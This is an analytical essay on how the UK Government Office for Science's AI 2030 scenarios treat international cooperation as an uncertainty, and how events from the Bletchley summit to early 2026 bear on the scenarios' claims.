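# International cooperation as an uncertainty in government AI scenarios

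## How governments build scenarios, and where international cooperation enters

Officials use government foresight, the structured study of several possible futures, to test their plans rather than to predict what will happen. Several governments have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). They write a handful of contrasting accounts of, say, the year 2030, varying the factors that nobody can predict: how capable AI systems become, who controls them, how safe they are, and how far countries cooperate. International cooperation differs from the other factors because governments both study it and produce it.

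The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, builds Britain's AI scenarios. It has published two sets, each with five scenarios about 2030. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) summarised the first set on 25 October 2023. That paper was an annex to *Frontier AI* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) prepared for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November. GO-Science promised the full version "shortly". The full version, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), is dated January 2024 but went online on 28 April 2025, eighteen months after the summary. Departments were already using these scenarios to test policies when GO-Science replaced them with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) on 15 June 2026.

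### Forecasts, scenarios and critical uncertainties

GO-Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* (2025) argues for foresight on the grounds that officials who base policy on the world as it is today end up constantly responding to change. They could use forecasts instead, but according to GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), most forecasting models project historical trends forward. An analyst can vary an assumption such as economic growth to get high, medium and low results, but the model still assumes that the system as a whole works in the same way, and that assumption becomes less reliable the further ahead one looks. Scenario writers start from the possibility that the system itself will change.

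AI is hard to forecast. The UK government paper of October 2023 lists factors that a quantitative forecast may miss, including the effects of regulation and public acceptance, and what people might achieve by combining AI systems. It also reports that GO-Science asked experts when an initial artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks) would arrive. Their answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. An average of the numerical answers would probably be of little use to a department.

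A scenario, by contrast, is an internally consistent account of one possible future, and GO-Science does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. It puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of the 2026 set and explains this by distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty. Under deep uncertainty, even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, so more data or better calculations would not settle how likely each scenario is. A reader who finds a cooperative future in the set therefore cannot tell whether GO-Science thinks it as likely as not or very unlikely, and cannot use the set alone to decide how much to spend on preparing for it.

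To choose what should differ between the scenarios, the toolkit has participants chart every driver of change by how much it matters to the policy and how certain its outcome is. Officials should act now on drivers that are important and certain. Drivers that are important but uncertain are the critical uncertainties, and these go into the scenarios. Unimportant but uncertain drivers should be tracked, and the rest can wait. Calling international cooperation a critical uncertainty therefore means claiming that it matters a great deal and that nobody can predict how it will turn out.

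In 2023 GO-Science expected frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of their day, to keep improving for the next few years. It also expected a few companies to stay at or near the front. It built both expectations into all five scenarios. The October 2023 paper, however, calls international coordination a key uncertainty, on the grounds that it will shape how competitive pressure between companies and between nations develops.

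### From 27 uncertainties to five stories

The standard exercise in the toolkit uses only two critical uncertainties. Participants cross them to make a two-by-two grid and write a story for each of the four quarters. In the 2025 guide's sample grid, one axis runs from "Nations are open" to "Nations are closed" and the other from Britain as a leader in innovation to Britain as a follower. Because participants keep all four combinations, two of the stories must include open nations.

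Two is a small number of uncertainties for a subject like AI. For its 2023 AI scenarios, GO-Science combined expert workshops with general morphological analysis, a method in which analysts list every combination of outcomes and remove those whose parts contradict each other. GO-Science's *The new Futures Toolkit is here!* (2023) announced the method's addition to the office's manual in June 2023, when the AI project was already under way. The work had four stages.

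1. *Choosing the uncertainties.* Desk research and workshops produced 27 sub-uncertainties, which the team grouped into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context.
2. *Setting the extremes.* For each of the five the team drew an axis between two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. GO-Science concedes that this is an "unrealistically binary simplification" and defends it as the only way to reach a manageable number of scenarios.
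3. *Narrowing down.* Five axes with two ends each make 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and struck out combinations that looked particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted, and five went through as "sufficiently diverse and interesting".
4. *Writing the narratives.* The team turned the five combinations into full stories and put back the detail that the two-ended axes had left out, scoring each story from 1 to 5 on every axis.

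More than 70 experts took part in the workshops and reviews. They worked quickly to be ready for the summit, and GO-Science warns that some evidence or perspectives may be missing.

Cooperation enters at the first stage, where the team grouped four sub-uncertainties under "geopolitical context": cooperation on AI itself, cooperation on other global issues such as climate change, the level of conflict in the world, and whether supply chains stay global or countries bring production home. At the higher end of the resulting axis, partners share resources, align their regulations, and see less conflict and less disruption of supply. At the lower end, all of this is reversed. Combining the four is a reasonable way to limit the number of axes, but they can vary independently. Rivals might fight a proxy war and still agree on how to test dangerous models, or live in peace while each bloc regulates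 AI in its own way, and neither world fits naturally on the axis.

The 2026 set uses the same method with modest changes. GO-Science moved labour displacement out of the uncertainty about use and into its own axis, bringing the total to six. It also renamed the geopolitical axis "global cooperation". Six axes would give 64 combinations, but the methodology chapter repeats the first round's figures of 32, 13 and 5 without a new count.

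### How a consistency check removes futures

The third stage has the most influence on which kinds of cooperation readers see. The simplified example here uses two opinions from GO-Science's experts but is not GO-Science's own calculation. It has three axes: capability (high or low), openness (anyone can get and adapt the models, or a few firms control access) and cooperation (high or low). These make eight combinations, four of which have high cooperation.

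Now suppose the experts judge that high capability and high cooperation don't go together, because powerful systems set off an arms race. Suppose they also judge that open access and high cooperation don't go together, because it is hard to cooperate over something nobody controls.

| Capability | Openness | Cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Open | High | Out, on both judgements |
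| High | Controlled | High | Out, on the first |
| Low | Open | High | Out, on the second |
| Low | Controlled | High | In |
| High | Open | Low | In |
| High | Controlled | Low | In |
| Low | Open | Low | In |
| Low | Controlled | Low | In |

Cooperation is high in four of the eight initial combinations but in only one of the five that remain, and in that one AI has turned out weak. This narrowing happens before anyone writes a narrative. An official who later reads scenarios based on these five will not find one where AI is powerful and countries work together on it, and may not notice that it is missing.

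A single forbidden pair removes more combinations as the number of axes grows, from two of eight with three axes to eight of 32 with five. If experts forbid four pairs that form a chain (first axis with second, second with third, and so on), 13 of the 32 combinations survive. GO-Science also reached 13, but this arithmetic is not a reconstruction of what its experts did. The methodology chapter gives the totals but not the pairs.

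The GO-Science report includes tables in which experts named the outcomes they found "most strongly coherent" with each other. They matched high capability with low cooperation, because highly capable systems could plausibly drive an arms race. They also matched controlled access with high cooperation, and high capability with controlled access, on the view that big technology firms with a lot of computing power would be the ones to build such systems. Starting from high capability, the first match leads to low cooperation, but the other two together lead to high cooperation. The team had to decide which to give more weight. It clearly did not treat every match as binding, because one of the five final scenarios includes highly capable open-source models. But none of the five combines high capability with high cooperation.

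I think the weak point is the step from "plausible" to "incoherent". The toolkit reserves a "No" for outcomes that wouldn't happen together. But an arms race is only a tendency, and a capability that frightens everyone could also give rivals a reason to agree on rules. The UK government paper of October 2023 describes a world of high cooperation with a few tightly controlled and highly capable models, the second row of the table, as an example of how the uncertainties might interact. Experts who exclude a combination like that are judging its likelihood, which the method is not supposed to involve. The toolkit does mention a gentler option, which is to score each pair from −2 to +2 instead of answering yes or no, so that an unlikely pair can stay in with a lower score. Some combinations still have to be cut, because ministers won't read 32 scenarios, and experts who argue pair by pair at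 least have to give their reasons.

GO-Science also deliberately excluded any largely benign scenario from its 2023 set. Its experts had associated high cooperation with safer systems and with wider, more trusted use of AI. If they were right, excluding benign scenarios will tend to exclude cooperative ones too.

### The rule on policy

GO-Science left out the benign futures because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action, which it had decided to keep out of the scenarios. It did so because the scenarios are used for stress-testing, in which officials take a policy and ask how it would perform in each one. GO-Science's worksheet *Policy stress-testing* has groups sort policies into robust, redundant and in need of modification, and tells facilitators to stop groups from changing a scenario to make a policy work better. Officials would learn little from the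 test if the scenario already contained the policy or a rival to it.

The rule causes no trouble for most axes. A writer can describe a leap in capability, for example, without mentioning government action. But treaties, shared standards and joint inspections are government actions, so how much of the cooperation axis a writer can use depends on whose actions the rule excludes.

The documents for the 2023 scenarios are inconsistent about which governments can take new action. The October 2023 paper says the scenarios avoid "new government interventions", without naming a country, and the full report repeats the phrase. Elsewhere, the full report describes the scenarios as free of *UK* government intervention. If the exclusion covers all governments, the axis can show wars, chip shortages and the fate of initiatives that already existed in 2023, but not a new agreement. This restricts the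 cooperative end of the axis more than the other, because countries can drift apart through conflict and neglect without new policy, but can hardly align their regulations without it. If the exclusion covers only the UK, other governments can still reach agreements while the UK takes no new action.

The 2026 set takes the narrow approach, with a stated principle that excludes only policy intervention by the UK government. One sentence in the limitations says government interventions in general are out of scope, but that can't be the rule the set follows, because nations agree on shared standards for governing AI at the upper end of the new cooperation axis. Under the narrow rule, writers can show a successful agreement and describe what other states did to reach it.

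The scenarios still can't show Britain helping to bring about an agreement, as it tried to do when it convened the 2023 summit. If the agreement includes Britain, the narrative has to assume that Britain signs and leave out the policy behind that decision. The scenarios therefore treat cooperation as an external factor for British officials, like the price of oil. This is useful for testing whether a plan would survive with or without cooperation, but much less useful to someone at the Foreign Office who wants to know how to secure it. The 2023 report recommends a separate exercise for such questions, called backcasting, in which a government picks the future it wants and works back to the steps that would lead there.

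## What the UK's 2023 scenarios assume about cooperation

In the UK government paper of October 2023, GO-Science points out that nobody knows when new AI capabilities will emerge, so nobody knows what state the world will be in when they do. Governments might face the first really dangerous model during a war or while relations between them are improving. GO-Science names four factors that will affect whether they can agree on how to handle it: how far they accept that AI needs regulation, how much conflict there is, how fast economies grow, and what limits countries put on trade in AI hardware.

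In the full report, dated January 2024, GO-Science drops economic growth from the list and adds cooperation on other global problems, especially climate change. The stories reflect both changes, as worsening climate change helps produce the most cooperative of the five futures, and the rate of growth never explains why countries do or don't cooperate.

### The evidence on geopolitics

By late 2023 governments had agreed to several texts on AI. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, had adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The 29 partners in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence had committed to principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The G7's Hiroshima process called for global standards while letting countries differ, and 28 countries, including China and the United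 States, had just endorsed a declaration at Britain's summit. GO-Science also lists the White House's AI Bill of Rights and the EU's proposed AI Act, the strictest of these texts, but each covers only one jurisdiction.

GO-Science singles out relations between the United States and China, the two biggest state actors in AI, as important. Its evidence on those relations pointed away from cooperation. The US government had announced that it would ban American investment in China's AI, quantum computing and advanced chip industries from 2024, on national security grounds.

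The argument that cooperation on one issue leads to cooperation on others is based mainly on the years after 1945, when countries set up the United Nations, the Bretton Woods financial system and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in quick succession. GO-Science suggests that cooperation on climate change might similarly lead to cooperation on AI. The comparison is loose because the post-war institutions followed a shared victory, and climate talks have produced no comparable success. GO-Science notes that the United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021.

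GO-Science says that more conflict generally makes cooperation harder, but its main example, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, also strengthened relations between Western countries and their allies. Finland joined NATO in 2023, and the alliance built closer ties with Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. War between blocs can deepen cooperation inside one of them, another outcome that a single cooperation axis can't easily show.

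The most concrete evidence concerns supply chains. Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips. Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami affected 75% of the global supply of hydrogen peroxide and 25% of silicon wafer production, and several chip plants closed for months. GO-Science concludes that a conflict between key suppliers would have worldwide effects. It describes American efforts to rebuild domestic production, with more than $50 billion from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, as a way to reduce exposure to such a conflict.

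### The five stories

The full report scores the five scenarios as follows. A high score for access means that the leading models are open.

| Scenario | Cooperation | Capability | Access | Safety | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | **1** | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | **1** | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | **2** | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | **2** | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
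| AI Disappoints | **3** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

In **Unpredictable Advanced AI**, conflict is both a cause and a result of the crisis. Tensions persist through the 2020s, and in 2025 a conflict disrupts supplies from a key chip manufacturer, leaving only the biggest laboratories able to afford chips. Open-source developers respond by working on systems that need less computing power. Late in the decade, they combine several narrow tools into agents that can plan and act on their own. Hostile groups, which have followed the work closely, deploy the agents as soon as they are released. The new cyber and military capabilities lead to incidents and then to conflicts between blocs, which struggle to cooperate in dealing with the damage.

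The step from a chip shortage to an open-source breakthrough is probably the weakest in this chain. A shortage could just as easily leave open developers with too little computing power to build anything important. Most of the experts behind the UK government paper did not expect open-source models to catch up with the leading laboratories, partly because open developers lacked the money and computing power. The scenario can still be useful for testing a policy, but several unlikely things have to happen before the blocs fall out over AI.

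**AI Disrupts the Workforce** also scores 1, because countries compete fiercely over the economy and technology, race their adversaries to develop AI, and share few resources or capabilities. In the full report, Western countries have made some headway by 2030 in producing advanced semiconductors at home. This makes the blocs less dependent on each other and, GO-Science argues, raises the risk of conflict. The evidence chapter treats dependence on foreign chips as a weakness, whereas in this scenario mutual dependence helps to keep the peace. Both can be true, because a country with its own chip plants is safer from a blockade and also has less to lose from a dispute. GO-Science doesn't discuss which effect it expects to be larger, though this matters when deciding whether to fund a chip plant.

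The same scenario has the highest safety score in the set, even though GO-Science's experts had associated low cooperation with less safe systems. Its AI is safe in the narrow sense that companies control access tightly and the systems mostly do what their operators expect. The harm comes from unemployment, poverty and biased decisions. So GO-Science thinks AI systems could become technically reliable without much international agreement, which is a difficulty for the view that cooperation is a precondition for safety.

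**AI "Wild West"** has weaker systems and many more suppliers. Criminals use AI for fraud on a large scale, and governments struggle to hold them to account across borders. Authoritarian states make advances using data from their own surveillance and public services, and sell the resulting products abroad. The October version mentions only concerns that these products might enable espionage or interference, but in the full report people have begun to use them for both. GO-Science says countries fail to agree because governments are too busy with the immediate crisis to settle how to manage AI in the long run, and because the blocs have different priorities and values. The full report adds that fundamental differences with other blocs would remain even if democratic countries agreed on a way forward.

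Cooperation starts much better in **Advanced AI on a Knife Edge**. Through the 2020s governments and leading companies declare that they intend to collaborate on safe and reliable AI, and they make some progress, especially on safety measures. Then a company launches a system that it calls artificial general intelligence, and the evidence seems to support the claim. The October 2023 version ends with a new "dash for AI" in 2030, as countries and companies position themselves. The full report leaves out the dash. Instead, governments can't agree on how to make the new systems safe when so much of society already relies on AI, the power of the big technology companies hinders global regulation, and progress is slow.

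In a race, governments may know what a safe agreement would look like and still refuse to sign because a rival might gain, whereas in the later version they don't know what to agree on. Inspectors who could verify compliance would help with the first problem, and better methods for testing AI systems would help with the second. A department that read only the October summary would plan for a race. GO-Science does not explain why it changed the ending.

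**AI Disappoints** has the highest cooperation score, but it is only a 3. AI improves slowly, and investors move to fusion energy and quantum computing. Towards the end of the decade, countries become more willing to work together because the effects of climate change are getting worse and some of the harm from AI has become serious enough to act on. GO-Science describes only this willingness and leaves open whether collaboration on other global problems will speed up action on AI. It adds that a slowdown could make a global consensus on regulation easier to reach, but that policymakers might then give regulation a lower priority. A skills shortage could also force Britain to attract skilled migrants, which would affect its relations with other countries.

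### No coordinated world

GO-Science called international cooperation one of the five most important and uncertain factors, but its 2023 scenarios vary it less than any of the others. Cooperation scores run only from 1 to 3, while capability, access and safety each run from 1 to 5 and use runs from 2 to 5. Two scenarios score lower for cooperation than the "Wild West" and none scores 4 or 5, so the common description of the set as running from a "wild west" to coordinated worlds is wrong at both ends.

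Neither the October 2023 summaries nor the longer narratives contain a working international agreement on AI in 2030. The closest is in the Knife Edge scenario, where the new system passes "the agreed checks and guardrails". The narrative does not mention who agreed them, but an exercise later in the GO-Science report refers to checks agreed between government and leading laboratories, which sounds more like an arrangement between a state and its companies than a treaty. The agreement among democracies in the "Wild West" is hypothetical, and in AI Disappoints countries have only become more willing to cooperate. None of the five narratives mentions what became of the UNESCO recommendation or the Hiroshima process, although both already existed in October 2023 and a rule against new policy would not have excluded them. The narratives in the full report don't mention the declaration from Britain's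 summit either.

Some of this follows from the decision to leave out largely benign futures. But the full report also indicates that GO-Science thought a strong agreement unlikely. The exercise on shocks uses global harmony around safety standards for the industry as its example of something "we don't expect". The geopolitics chapter has two "wildcards", radical outcomes that GO-Science considers possible but unlikely by 2030, and neither involves more cooperation. In one, technology companies come to influence world events at least as effectively as states. In the other, "global dissonance", states compete economically, impose export controls, build their own chip supply chains and disregard safety. Apart from the disregard for safety, this second wildcard is close to AI Disrupts the Workforce. It is odd that GO-Science calls an outcome unlikely in one chapter and builds a main scenario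 on much of it in the next, yet mentions universal safety standards only in a one-line example of a surprise.

None of the five scenarios assumes strong international cooperation, so a plan that depends on other countries' help, such as relying on foreign regulators to test models before they reach Britain, will run into trouble in all of them. Officials will rightly conclude that it is fragile. But testing against these scenarios won't expose a plan that would fail only if countries cooperated. For example, a department might want to attract AI companies by offering lighter rules than other countries do. An international agreement on common rules would remove that advantage, but nobody using the 2023 scenarios would have to consider that possibility.

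GO-Science nevertheless strongly recommends cooperation. Its executive summary names stronger international collaboration as one of three "low regret" areas, along with tackling bias and improving AI skills, because problems are harder to manage when governments' countermeasures are not global. The policy notes for each of the five scenarios repeat the advice. The UK government paper of October 2023 adds, more specifically, that transparency and oversight achieve much less when they apply in only a few jurisdictions. The full report also predicts that a lack of cooperation will lead to duplicated investment, incoherent regulation and a divided research community with less evidence to draw on.

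The advice may well be right, but the scenarios don't test it. To find out whether cooperation is a low-regret choice, an official would have to compare worlds with a lot of cooperation to worlds with little, and account for its downsides. For example, sharing safety research with a rival might also help the rival build better systems, and negotiators might accept weak common standards to keep all parties in an agreement. None of the five narratives contains enough cooperation for these problems to arise.

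The full report has a separate "vision of a positive AI future", which covers the economy, public services, science and society but does not describe international cooperation. The benefits, which include higher productivity, more personal education, faster drug discovery and less isolation, are mostly the work of companies, researchers and public bodies. GO-Science mentions cooperation only afterwards, when it explains why it left such a future out of the scenario set and says that getting there would take national and international government action. The chapter on using the scenarios lists international collaboration first among the things that a favourable future would obviously include. Neither passage explains what countries would agree to or who would check that they complied.

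The public engagement adds almost nothing on this question. The research company Thinks brought together 32 people in three places for two workshops each. It asked them to weigh four factors: safety, capability, use and constraints. Geopolitics was the only one of the five critical uncertainties with no counterpart on the list. Participants put safety first. They assigned responsibility for AI to government and regulators, organisations that use it, schools and universities, and individuals, but not to any international body. They hoped AI would help Britain to have global influence and keep up with scientific developments abroad, which is closer to a wish to compete than to cooperate. They preferred the AI Disappoints scenario because it frightened them less and seemed to have high safety and firm constraints. Because nobody asked participants to rank cooperation, these results don't show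 that the public doesn't care about it.

### Why harm blocks agreement in one story and helps it in another

In "AI Disappoints", harm from AI makes countries more willing to cooperate, although GO-Science notes that the scale and severity of misuse are relatively low compared with the other scenarios. Countries can't agree in the "Wild West", where there is far more harm. "AI Disappoints" scores higher on cooperation despite having less harm, so the scenarios don't assume that more harm simply produces more cooperation.

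GO-Science's first reason for the "Wild West", that the crisis takes up everyone's attention, is not very convincing on its own. Ministers have limited time, but a government that can't catch fraudsters because they operate from abroad needs foreign police to share evidence and make arrests, so dealing with the immediate crisis should push it towards cooperation. GO-Science's post-war example also suggests that a disaster can produce a burst of agreements once it is over. The "Wild West" story stops in 2030, while the crisis is still going on, so perhaps the agreement comes later.

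The second, stronger reason is that governments in the "Wild West" scenario have grounds to suspect that other states are behind some of the harm. Negotiating shared rules with a government is hard when its products may be spying on you, and letting its inspectors near your own systems is harder still. In "AI Disappoints", the harm comes from people who misuse AI against vulnerable groups and from systems that make mistakes, so governments can discuss it without accusing one another.

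In Unpredictable Advanced AI, intelligence services know by 2030 that terrorists are using the new tools to develop biological weapons. Cooperation is at its minimum because blocs of countries are already in conflict, even though every government would presumably want to stop the terrorists. The three stories together suggest that harm helps cooperation when governments don't blame one another for it. This is an inference from the narratives, as GO-Science doesn't make the comparison.

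It is also an inference from stories that differ in several other ways. AI Disappoints has much weaker AI than the "Wild West", so countries have less to gain from a lead, and worsening climate change separately pushes them to cooperate. A reader can't tell how much the harm contributed. A better test would be a serious accident at an AI company that no state was responsible for, while AI was advancing quickly. If rival governments then moved closer together, that would suggest that the size of the harm matters less than who caused it.

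### Claims that events can test

The narratives and their policy notes contain at least eight claims about what brings cooperation about or prevents it.

1. A conflict that disrupts chip supplies pushes developers towards open models that need less computing power. A shortage that left the largest laboratories further ahead would contradict this.
2. Once hostile groups have powerful open models, incidents between blocs follow and make cooperation harder. The opposite result would be an incident that brought rival governments to the table.
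3. Economic competition over AI reduces cooperation, so governments should set up arrangements before the large economic effects arrive. An agreement between rivals at the height of such a race would count against the claim.
4. Making chips at home reduces dependence between blocs and raises the risk of conflict. If relations stayed steady as new plants opened, that would be evidence against it.
5. Widespread misuse keeps governments too busy to agree on long-term rules.
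6. Suspicion of authoritarian states' AI systems limits agreement to like-minded countries. A pact that included those states while the suspicion lasted would contradict this.
7. Early collaboration on safety stalls when a much more general system appears. The claim fails if the new system frightens governments into moving faster.
8. Slower progress in AI, worsening climate change and moderate harm from AI make countries more willing to cooperate.

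The fifth claim is hard to test because governments that fail to agree can always blame other demands on their time. The eighth combines three causes, and GO-Science weakens the case for one of them by warning that policymakers may lose interest if AI progress slows.

For the seventh, an observer would also want to know which version of the Knife Edge story was coming true. A sign of the dash for AI would be governments starting to loosen safety requirements and citing their rivals as the reason. A sign of the later version would be that talks continued, with officials and scientists still arguing about which tests would show that the new systems are safe.

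## International cooperation from the Bletchley summit to spring 2026

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments signed or set up at least seven international arrangements on AI, and a group of companies signed another. Most commit their participants to very little. Only the Council of Europe's convention can legally bind a state, and only if the state ratifies it.

| Arrangement | Who took part | Legal force | What it asks for |
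|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None | A shared understanding of frontier AI risks, and further talks |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU, without China | None | Cooperation on safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, one of them Chinese | None | A published safety framework with limits on risk |
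| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | European and other states and the EU; the US signed, China did not | Binds states that ratify | Measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU, without China | None | Joint research and testing |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | None | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
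| UN scientific panel and global dialogue, August 2025 | Open to all UN members | No duties on national AI policy | A yearly scientific report and a yearly meeting |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US, UK and China | None | Voluntary work on access, skills and trustworthy AI |

### From Bletchley to the safety institutes

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describe the Bletchley Declaration as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). In the text published by the UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories affirm that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. They assign "a particularly strong responsibility"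 for safety to developers of unusually powerful systems, and "encourage" but do not require them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The signatories used stronger language about the danger, acknowledging that AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Chambers reported for the trade publication *Technology Record*.

A smaller group met the next day to discuss testing. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair lists ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and xAI, but not China. China had joined the general statement on the first day, and in much of the cooperation that followed, it again joined general statements but not the practical work.

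Ministers told the UK Parliament about two results of the summit that proved more durable than the declaration. One was a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, which has since become a regular international assessment of AI risks. The other was Britain's AI Safety Institute, which would build the government's own ability to test models. South Korea also agreed to co-host a virtual follow-up summit within six months, and France an in-person one later.

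At Seoul in May 2024, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed a declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. Ministers from a wider group of countries promised to work on thresholds for severe risk, but China, which attended, didn't sign their statement. The companies made a more specific promise. Before the French summit, each would publish a framework setting out when a model's risks would become intolerable, and it wouldn't develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, was among the signatories. Each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could enforce them, so the promise depended on a company's willingness to keep it even when a rival was ahead.

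The institutes formed their network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. They ran joint tests to find out whether they got the same results from the same models, which inspectors would need to know in any future inspection system. The work continued under other names after the politics changed. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and by the end of the year the network had also dropped "safety" from its title.

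The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Britain, the EU and the United States signed on the first day. Signing doesn't oblige a state to apply the convention, which enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. The convention doesn't cover national defence, states can exempt activities that protect their national security, and each state decides how to apply the principles to private companies. Even if every signatory ratified it, the convention would do little about a military race or a dangerous model in a company's laboratory.

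US and Chinese officials also met directly, in Geneva in May 2024, to discuss AI risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no means of verification, but it addressed a specific danger, which few of the larger agreements did.

### The American turn

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed an order that made American dominance in AI the aim of policy. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, presented AI as a race the United States had to win. It called for exports of American AI to allies and for diplomats to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. But it also directed officials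 to keep evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

Other countries saw the change at the Paris summit in February 2025. Vice-President Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and the United States declined to sign the final statement, which China signed. Britain also declined, but its stated reason was that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

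The United States took the same position at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a panel of 40 scientists and a global dialogue, neither of which covers military AI. The scientists serve as individuals and write a yearly report that does not prescribe policy. The dialogue's first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 for the panel's members, with only the United States and Paraguay against.

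Within days, however, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, as did Britain and China. This regained signatures lost at Paris, but the declaration consists of voluntary initiatives, and Kratsios repeated at the summit that his government rejected global governance. The Americans could sign because the text required nothing they objected to. The number of signatures is a poor measure of cooperation, since Delhi drew more than Seoul, where companies promised considerably more.

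### Chips and Chinese open-weight models

The United States began restricting chip exports to China in October 2022, and the Biden administration tightened the controls two weeks before Britain brought American and Chinese officials together at Bletchley. In December 2024 the administration added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly. In January 2025 it announced a system that would have sorted countries into three tiers with different access to chips.

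Trump scrapped the tiers in May 2025, before companies had to comply. He first tightened limits on chip sales to China, then loosened them. In April 2025 his officials required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. That summer they agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for a 25% share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. China meanwhile discouraged its companies from buying the H20, and in October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, minerals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed a truce under which China suspended those controls for a year.

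By then DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had changed the argument about what export controls could achieve. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek said it had trained the underlying model for about $5.6 million on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a type made for the Chinese market that Washington had since banned. That figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research or the cost of buying the chips. Three other Chinese companies, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, also released strong open-weight models during 2025.

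### How the 2023 claims have fared

GO-Science's idea that a chip shortage would push developers towards efficient open models now looks more plausible than it did in 2023. The war that cuts off a key manufacturer in its 2025 scenario didn't happen, but export controls made chips scarce for Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. However, DeepSeek is owned by a hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the controls began, whereas the scenario describes a loose community of open-source developers. The link between scarcity and efficiency has some support, but every developer has reasons to cut costs, and nobody can say how much of the efficiency the controls caused.

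The next step in that story, in which hostile groups use open models and set off conflicts between blocs, remains untested. The best-known case of state misuse in the period involved a closed American model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude system to attack about 30 organisations. The attack didn't lead to a public crisis between the American and Chinese governments, or to talks about preventing another one. It is weak evidence either way, because the known damage was small.

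Events have mostly supported the claim that economic competition reduces cooperation. American officials cited the race when they explained their policy, and they refused to sign in Paris and voted against the UN panel. But the nuclear understanding of November 2024 came while Washington was tightening chip controls, which is evidence against the stronger claim that competition prevents any agreement between rivals. Competition seems to have prevented broad commitments more than narrow ones. Neither side gives up a commercial advantage by keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, but a country that limits the training of large models could lose its lead.

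It is too early to judge whether making chips at home raises the risk of conflict. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started volume production in Arizona around the end of 2024, but Taiwan remained dominant. The rare-earth dispute is better evidence on the underlying idea that mutual dependence discourages conflict. The United States and China each relied on the other for something they couldn't quickly replace, and each used the other's reliance to put pressure on it before they settled. Mutual dependence therefore gave them the means to fight, though it probably also helped bring about the truce.

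There is little sign that misuse kept governments too busy to agree on long-term rules, as it does in the "Wild West" scenario. Officials kept meeting at summits, and neither Washington nor London cited a lack of time as its reason for refusing to sign in Paris. But fraud and other misuse never reached the level in the scenario, so this does not show whether more severe misuse would have that effect.

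One of the same scenario's turning points for 2025 may be the most accurate dated event in the set. GO-Science imagined AI services from authoritarian states going on sale around the world, cheap and capable enough to win some British users while many others stayed cautious. In January 2025, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download charts in Britain and the United States. Italy's data protection authority blocked it within days, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government devices.

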